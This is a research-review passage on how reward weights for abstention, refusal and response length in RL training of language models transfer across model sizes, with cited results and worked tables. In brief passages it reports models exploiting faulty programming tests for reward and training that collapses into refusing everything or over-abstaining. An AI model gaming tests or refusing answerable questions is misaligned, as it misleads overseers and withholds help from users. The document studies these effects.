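A model's starting behaviour can greatly affect the result of training, even when its size doesn't change. With r_abs at 0 on medical questions, Jha and colleagues found that the 2-billion-parameter Granite abstained 78% of the time after reinforcement learning alone. It abstained 73% of the time when they first fine-tuned it on data where "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, but only 7% when "I don't know" replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. Developers may also fine-tune the small and large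 models of one release differently, as Meta did by varying the share of safety examples in Llama 3. A larger model may also find ways to earn a reward that a smaller one never samples, as with the faulty programming tests.

The threshold depends on the whole reward, not just one weight. For example, a length penalty raises the threshold more for a model that writes longer answers. If abstaining earns 0, each token subtracts 0.0001 from the reward, and a large reasoning model's answers are 10,000 tokens longer than its abstentions, then even an answer that is certain to be right earns no more than abstaining.

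The KL weight needed also depends on the starting model. Che and colleagues calculated the smallest weight at which a policy that refuses everything scores worse than the starting policy. It was 0.139 for a model that initially answers 80% of questions and 0.041 for one that initially answers 99.9%.

Models can learn at different speeds because their early samples differ. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in Llama-3.1-8B. Early in training, most of the groups that influenced abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Group normalization cancels out the size of the reward gap in such groups, so lowering the abstention reward does not help. A stronger model should have fewer of these groups and might avoid the trap with the same reward weight, unless the developer also gives it harder questions.

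Wrongly rejecting correct answers also raises the threshold. With r_abs at 0.3, a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers raises it from 0.65 to 0.72, and one that rejects 30% raises it to 0.93. Above 35%, abstaining always has a higher expected reward than answering. Frontier models work on harder questions and give longer answers, which are probably harder to grade, so the rejection rate could easily be higher for the large model than for the small one.

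### Aiming for 40% abstention

A team might want its model to abstain on about 40% of questions. Suppose it tries r_abs = 0.3, which gives a threshold of 0.65, on the two idealized models from the earlier example. Of 100 questions, the weak model has a 90% chance of being right on 30, a 60% chance on another 30 and a 30% chance on the other 40. The strong model has those same chances on 60, 25 and 15 questions, respectively.

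| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions at r_abs = 0.3 | 70 | 40 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 90% | 90% |
| Values of r_abs that give 40 abstentions | −0.4 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Accuracy of the answers given at 40 abstentions | 75% | 90% |

The team would conclude that 0.3 suits the strong model and is far too high for the weak one, although both are equally reliable when they answer. If the team lowered the reward until the weak model also abstained on 40 questions, that model would answer less cautiously than the strong one, and 15 of its 60 answers would be wrong, compared with 6 of the strong model's 60.

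In Jha and colleagues' runs, Qwen abstained 41% of the time and Granite 100% of the time with a reward of 0.3. For Granite to abstain about 40% of the time after the random fine-tuning, the reward had to be between −0.2 and −0.1 on medical questions and about −0.5 on mathematics problems.

Results from Wei and colleagues suggest that a threshold carries over better. They trained every model with r_abs at 0, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The table covers two of these models, both of which could read retrieved web pages, and its figures are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

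| Question set | Abstention, Qwen2.5-7B | Abstention, Llama3.1-8B | Accuracy when answering, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy when answering, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 32% | 24% | 74% | 74% |
| NaturalQuestions | 31% | 21% | 69% | 68% |
| HotpotQA | 45% | 33% | 80% | 78% |
| MuSiQue | 83% | 69% | 48% | 49% |

Qwen abstained 8 to 14 points more often than Llama on every set, but their accuracy on the questions they answered differed by less than 3 points. The six models from 3 to 70 billion parameters show a similar pattern on CRAG. After training, their accuracy when answering varied less across models (69–77%, compared with 50–69% before), but their abstention rates varied more (24–46%, compared with 8–17% before).

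Accuracy on answered questions measures the threshold only indirectly, because it averages over every question above the threshold. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, this accuracy fell just below 50%, so both models must have answered some questions that they should have declined, and the threshold they had learned did not fully carry over.

A target abstention rate still makes sense when people have to handle each abstention. A clinic with enough staff to review 40% of questions cannot use a model that abstains on 70%, even if those abstentions are justified.

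### Choosing a weight from a threshold

A developer can decide how reliable an answer needs to be and calculate the weight from that. For example, a threshold of 0.9 requires r_abs = 0.8 or λ = 9, whatever the size of the model.

Refusal terms can work the same way. Suppose refusing a risky request earns k more reward than answering it, and answering a harmless request earns h more than refusing it. Refusing then has the higher expected reward when the probability that a request is risky exceeds h/(h + k). For a threshold of 10%, k must be nine times h. Different kinds of harm need different thresholds, because a 10% chance of helping with a weapon is much worse than a 10% chance of writing an offensive joke.

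The best evidence that a model can learn a range of thresholds comes from He and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a target p in the prompt, usually drawn at random between 0 and 0.9, and a penalty of p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. When they reproduced an earlier method that used ordinary GRPO, abstention was nearly the same for every target. They then removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that the size of the penalty affected the updates. As p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average abstention across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. They report that a single 30-billion-parameter model could also follow different targets.

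Without the division, questions with high targets dominate training, so he and colleagues multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − p)^b. At p = 0.9 and b = 0, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 9. At b = 1, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The threshold is 0.9 in both cases, but the updates are ten times smaller at b = 1. Keeping b at 1 throughout made it harder for the model to learn when to abstain, while keeping it at 0 risked unstable training, so they raised it gradually from 0 to 1. Two rewards with the same threshold can therefore train a model differently, and a developer who copies the threshold to a larger model without the scaling and its schedule may get different results.

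A model can also fall short of the threshold set for it. With a target of 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers were right only about 81% of the time. A developer would have to measure this shortfall at each model size and perhaps set the target above the reliability the product needs.

High thresholds also risk collapse. When AA-Omniscience launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero with an error penalty of 1. Che and colleagues infer that training the others on such questions with that penalty would at first push them towards answering nothing. This inference depends on each model answering whenever its confidence passes a sharp cut-off, and newer models may score better. But a developer who wants 90% reliability needs a penalty nine times as large. Training the model to report its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards would avoid this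 risk.

### Sweeping several sizes

Developers can also try several reward weights on small models of different sizes and extrapolate the best one to the full-size model. They already do this for settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the best annealing ratio, which governs how the learning rate falls during a run, was the same across model sizes. That result concerns pretraining, where performance usually changes smoothly with such settings.

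A curve fitted through widely spaced weights could miss an abrupt change in abstention, such as Granite's jump from 7% to 78% between two neighbouring rewards. Extrapolating the best length penalty to larger models would also be unreliable. Ling and colleagues preferred a weight of 2 at 1.5 billion parameters and 4 at 7 billion, but two points cannot establish that the best weight would double again, to 8, with the next similar increase in size. Setting the weight too high could also sharply reduce accuracy, as happened in their larger model just above its preferred weight.

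Fitting the weight against accuracy might work better than fitting it against parameter count, because accuracy explains more of the differences in abstention. Even a small sweep of five weights, three sizes and three seeds needs 45 runs, though most would use little compute.

Short runs of the large model may be more informative than full runs of small ones. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that extrapolating from smaller amounts of data predicted good learning rates much more accurately than extrapolating from smaller models. Training at the predicted rate took only 2% more compute than training at the best rate, and finding the predicted rate took less than 20% of the compute of a full sweep at the target scale. Short runs would have a further advantage for setting reward terms, because they would already reflect the large model's own accuracy,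 fine-tuning and grader errors.

Short runs can also be misleading. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that the best pretraining settings must be adjusted for longer training. The difference can be even larger with reward terms. For example, Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model took more than 6,000 steps to recover after it collapsed.

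### Letting training adjust the weight

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can set a limit on a behaviour and have the training program adjust the weight until the model meets it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach to language model training. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones. If J_R is the average helpfulness score and J_C is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, the policy maximizes

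J_R − λJ_C

where λ is now the weight on harm, called a Lagrange multiplier, and not an error penalty. After each update of the policy, the program also updates the multiplier:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ_C

where α sets the step size. With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, an average cost 2 above the limit raises λ to 1.08, and one 2 below the limit lowers it to 0.92. The weight on harm therefore grows while the model is too harmful and shrinks once it is safe enough.

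Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with seven constant weights from 0.01 to 100 on a 7-billion-parameter model. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the multiplier did, according to GPT-4's judgements. After three rounds of training, human raters labelled 2.5% of the responses harmful, down from 53.1%. They also collected new preference data and attack prompts between rounds, so the drop was not due to the multiplier alone.

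The method shifts some of the tuning to other settings. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues changed the starting multiplier from 1 to 0.5 and back, raised α from 0.01 to 0.04, and lowered the limit on average cost from 0 to −3. If one 7-billion-parameter model needed these changes, a much larger model might need others.

A limit on the average also allows rare but serious failures. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. The limit applies to the cost model's scores, so it is only as reliable as those scores. In the second and third rounds, the cost model misjudged whether a response was safe for about 15% of test responses.

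*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later applied the same update to models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text, so correcting a wrong balance doesn't require retraining.

For length, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use a simpler update:

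λ_new = λ + η(L/B − 1)

where L is the average response length, B the token budget and η the step size. They keep λ between zero and a ceiling. The ceiling stops a long right answer from scoring below a short wrong one, and with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000 it is 1. Only tokens over the budget count against a response. When every token counted, the model drifted towards extremely short responses. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method shortened responses by 52% and lowered average accuracy on four mathematics tests by 0.8 points.

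*LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) compares constant and adjusted length weights at two model sizes, using models from different families. The table shows average accuracy and response length on four sets of competition problems.

| Model | Target length | Constant weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4,000 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| 4B | 12,000 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
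| 4B | 8,000 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

Adjusting the weight helped in the first two cases and made almost no difference in the third. Li and colleagues still used different settings for different runs. The weight started at 0.1 for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger one, and the step size was ten times as large for the 8,000-token target as for the others.

All three adjusted models exceeded their length targets by 20% to 51% on the test problems. The update responds only to the average length on training problems, so a limit met in training may not hold on harder questions. The target may therefore need tuning to produce the desired length, as it did in *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), which applied a similar multiplier to questions about videos.

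Group normalization can also weaken the multiplier, because it cancels the length weight in groups where every response is right. In those groups, only a weight of exactly zero removes the pressure to be brief. A stronger model produces more such groups, so the program may have less control over the model's response length.

### Feedback on abstention

Zhang and colleagues used feedback to control abstention in their 7-billion-parameter search agent. They first estimated the chance p that a version trained without abstention would answer each question correctly. The basic reward for abstaining is then

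1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With γ = 1, abstaining is better when p is below 0.5. With γ = 0.2, it is better only when p is below about 0.25. If the model abstains more often in a batch than these estimates predict, the program lowers the reward for abstaining, and if it abstains less often, the program raises it.

This prevented the collapse that a small constant reward had caused in the model without worked examples of searching. With feedback and γ = 0.2, that model abstained on 25% of questions and answered 46% correctly. The version that began with worked examples abstained on 19% of questions and was correct on 66% of those it answered, compared with 56% when abstaining earned nothing. The share of all questions answered correctly fell by only 2 points. The abstention rate settled within 20 to 30 training steps.

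Because the method estimates p separately for each model, it could adapt to a larger one without a new abstention weight, although nobody seems to have tested this. But if the model improves during training, the estimates can go out of date, and the program still pushes the model towards the abstention rate that suited the weaker version. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method could make an agent refuse more often on topics it knows less well, such as minority cultures, giving some users less access to information.

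### Re-tuning as accuracy rises

A weight can become unsuitable within a single run, for much the same reason that it can fail to carry over between sizes. Length penalties show this most clearly. *SmartThinker* (2026) derives the largest length weight that never gives a right answer a negative advantage:

w ≤ e / (mean length reward − lowest length reward)

where e is the share of wrong answers in the group. Length rewards are negative for overlong right answers and zero for wrong ones. Suppose the difference in the denominator is 0.5. With half the answers wrong, the weight can be as high as 1. With one wrong answer in eight, the limit is 0.25, and with none it is zero. The safe weight therefore falls as the model improves. A larger model that starts with fewer errors would need a lower weight from the beginning.

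Strictly following this limit rules out any length penalty on questions where all the answers are right. These questions are often easy, and shorter reasoning would do little harm on them, so a developer might prefer to accept some negative advantages there and watch accuracy closely.

Error penalties, by contrast, can be raised as a model becomes more accurate. In Che and colleagues' theory, a penalty is safe while it stays below the model's ratio of right to wrong answers, which is 1.5 at 60% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. A developer who starts with a mild penalty and raises it therefore could not safely reach a threshold of 0.9, which corresponds to a penalty of 9, until the model answered about 90% of the training questions correctly. Adding easier questions would let the developer reach that threshold sooner.

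In principle, an abstention reward chosen from a threshold does not need to change as the model improves. More questions pass the threshold, so the model abstains less. This is another reason to prefer a target threshold to a target rate, which would make an improving model decline questions it has learned to answer.

Every change to a weight also makes the average reward harder to interpret. If the penalty rises halfway through a run, the reward may fall even though the model is improving. Developers who adjust weights therefore need to track accuracy, abstention and refusals of harmless requests separately.

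### What developers have published

Researchers at some companies have published reward terms in enough detail for others to copy. Wei and colleagues include researchers from Meta, He and colleagues include researchers from ByteDance, and Zhang and colleagues include researchers from Alibaba, and all three teams released their code. But they experimented on open-weight models, and a published reward is not evidence that the company trains its own products the same way.

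Moonshot and Meta have both published training details for models they released, but neither gives an abstention or refusal weight for both a small and a large model, or shows what happened when such a weight was too high. Moonshot's formula for the length term in Kimi k1.5 does not show how the weight should change with model size. Meta's Llama 3 report compares two model sizes, but only on the share of safety examples in supervised training.

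To be useful to other developers, a disclosure would have to include the weight, the other reward terms, whether the algorithm used group normalization, the grader's error rate, and each model's accuracy and abstention rate before and after training. It should also mention any reward applied to the model's reasoning, since penalizing the content of that reasoning can make it less informative.
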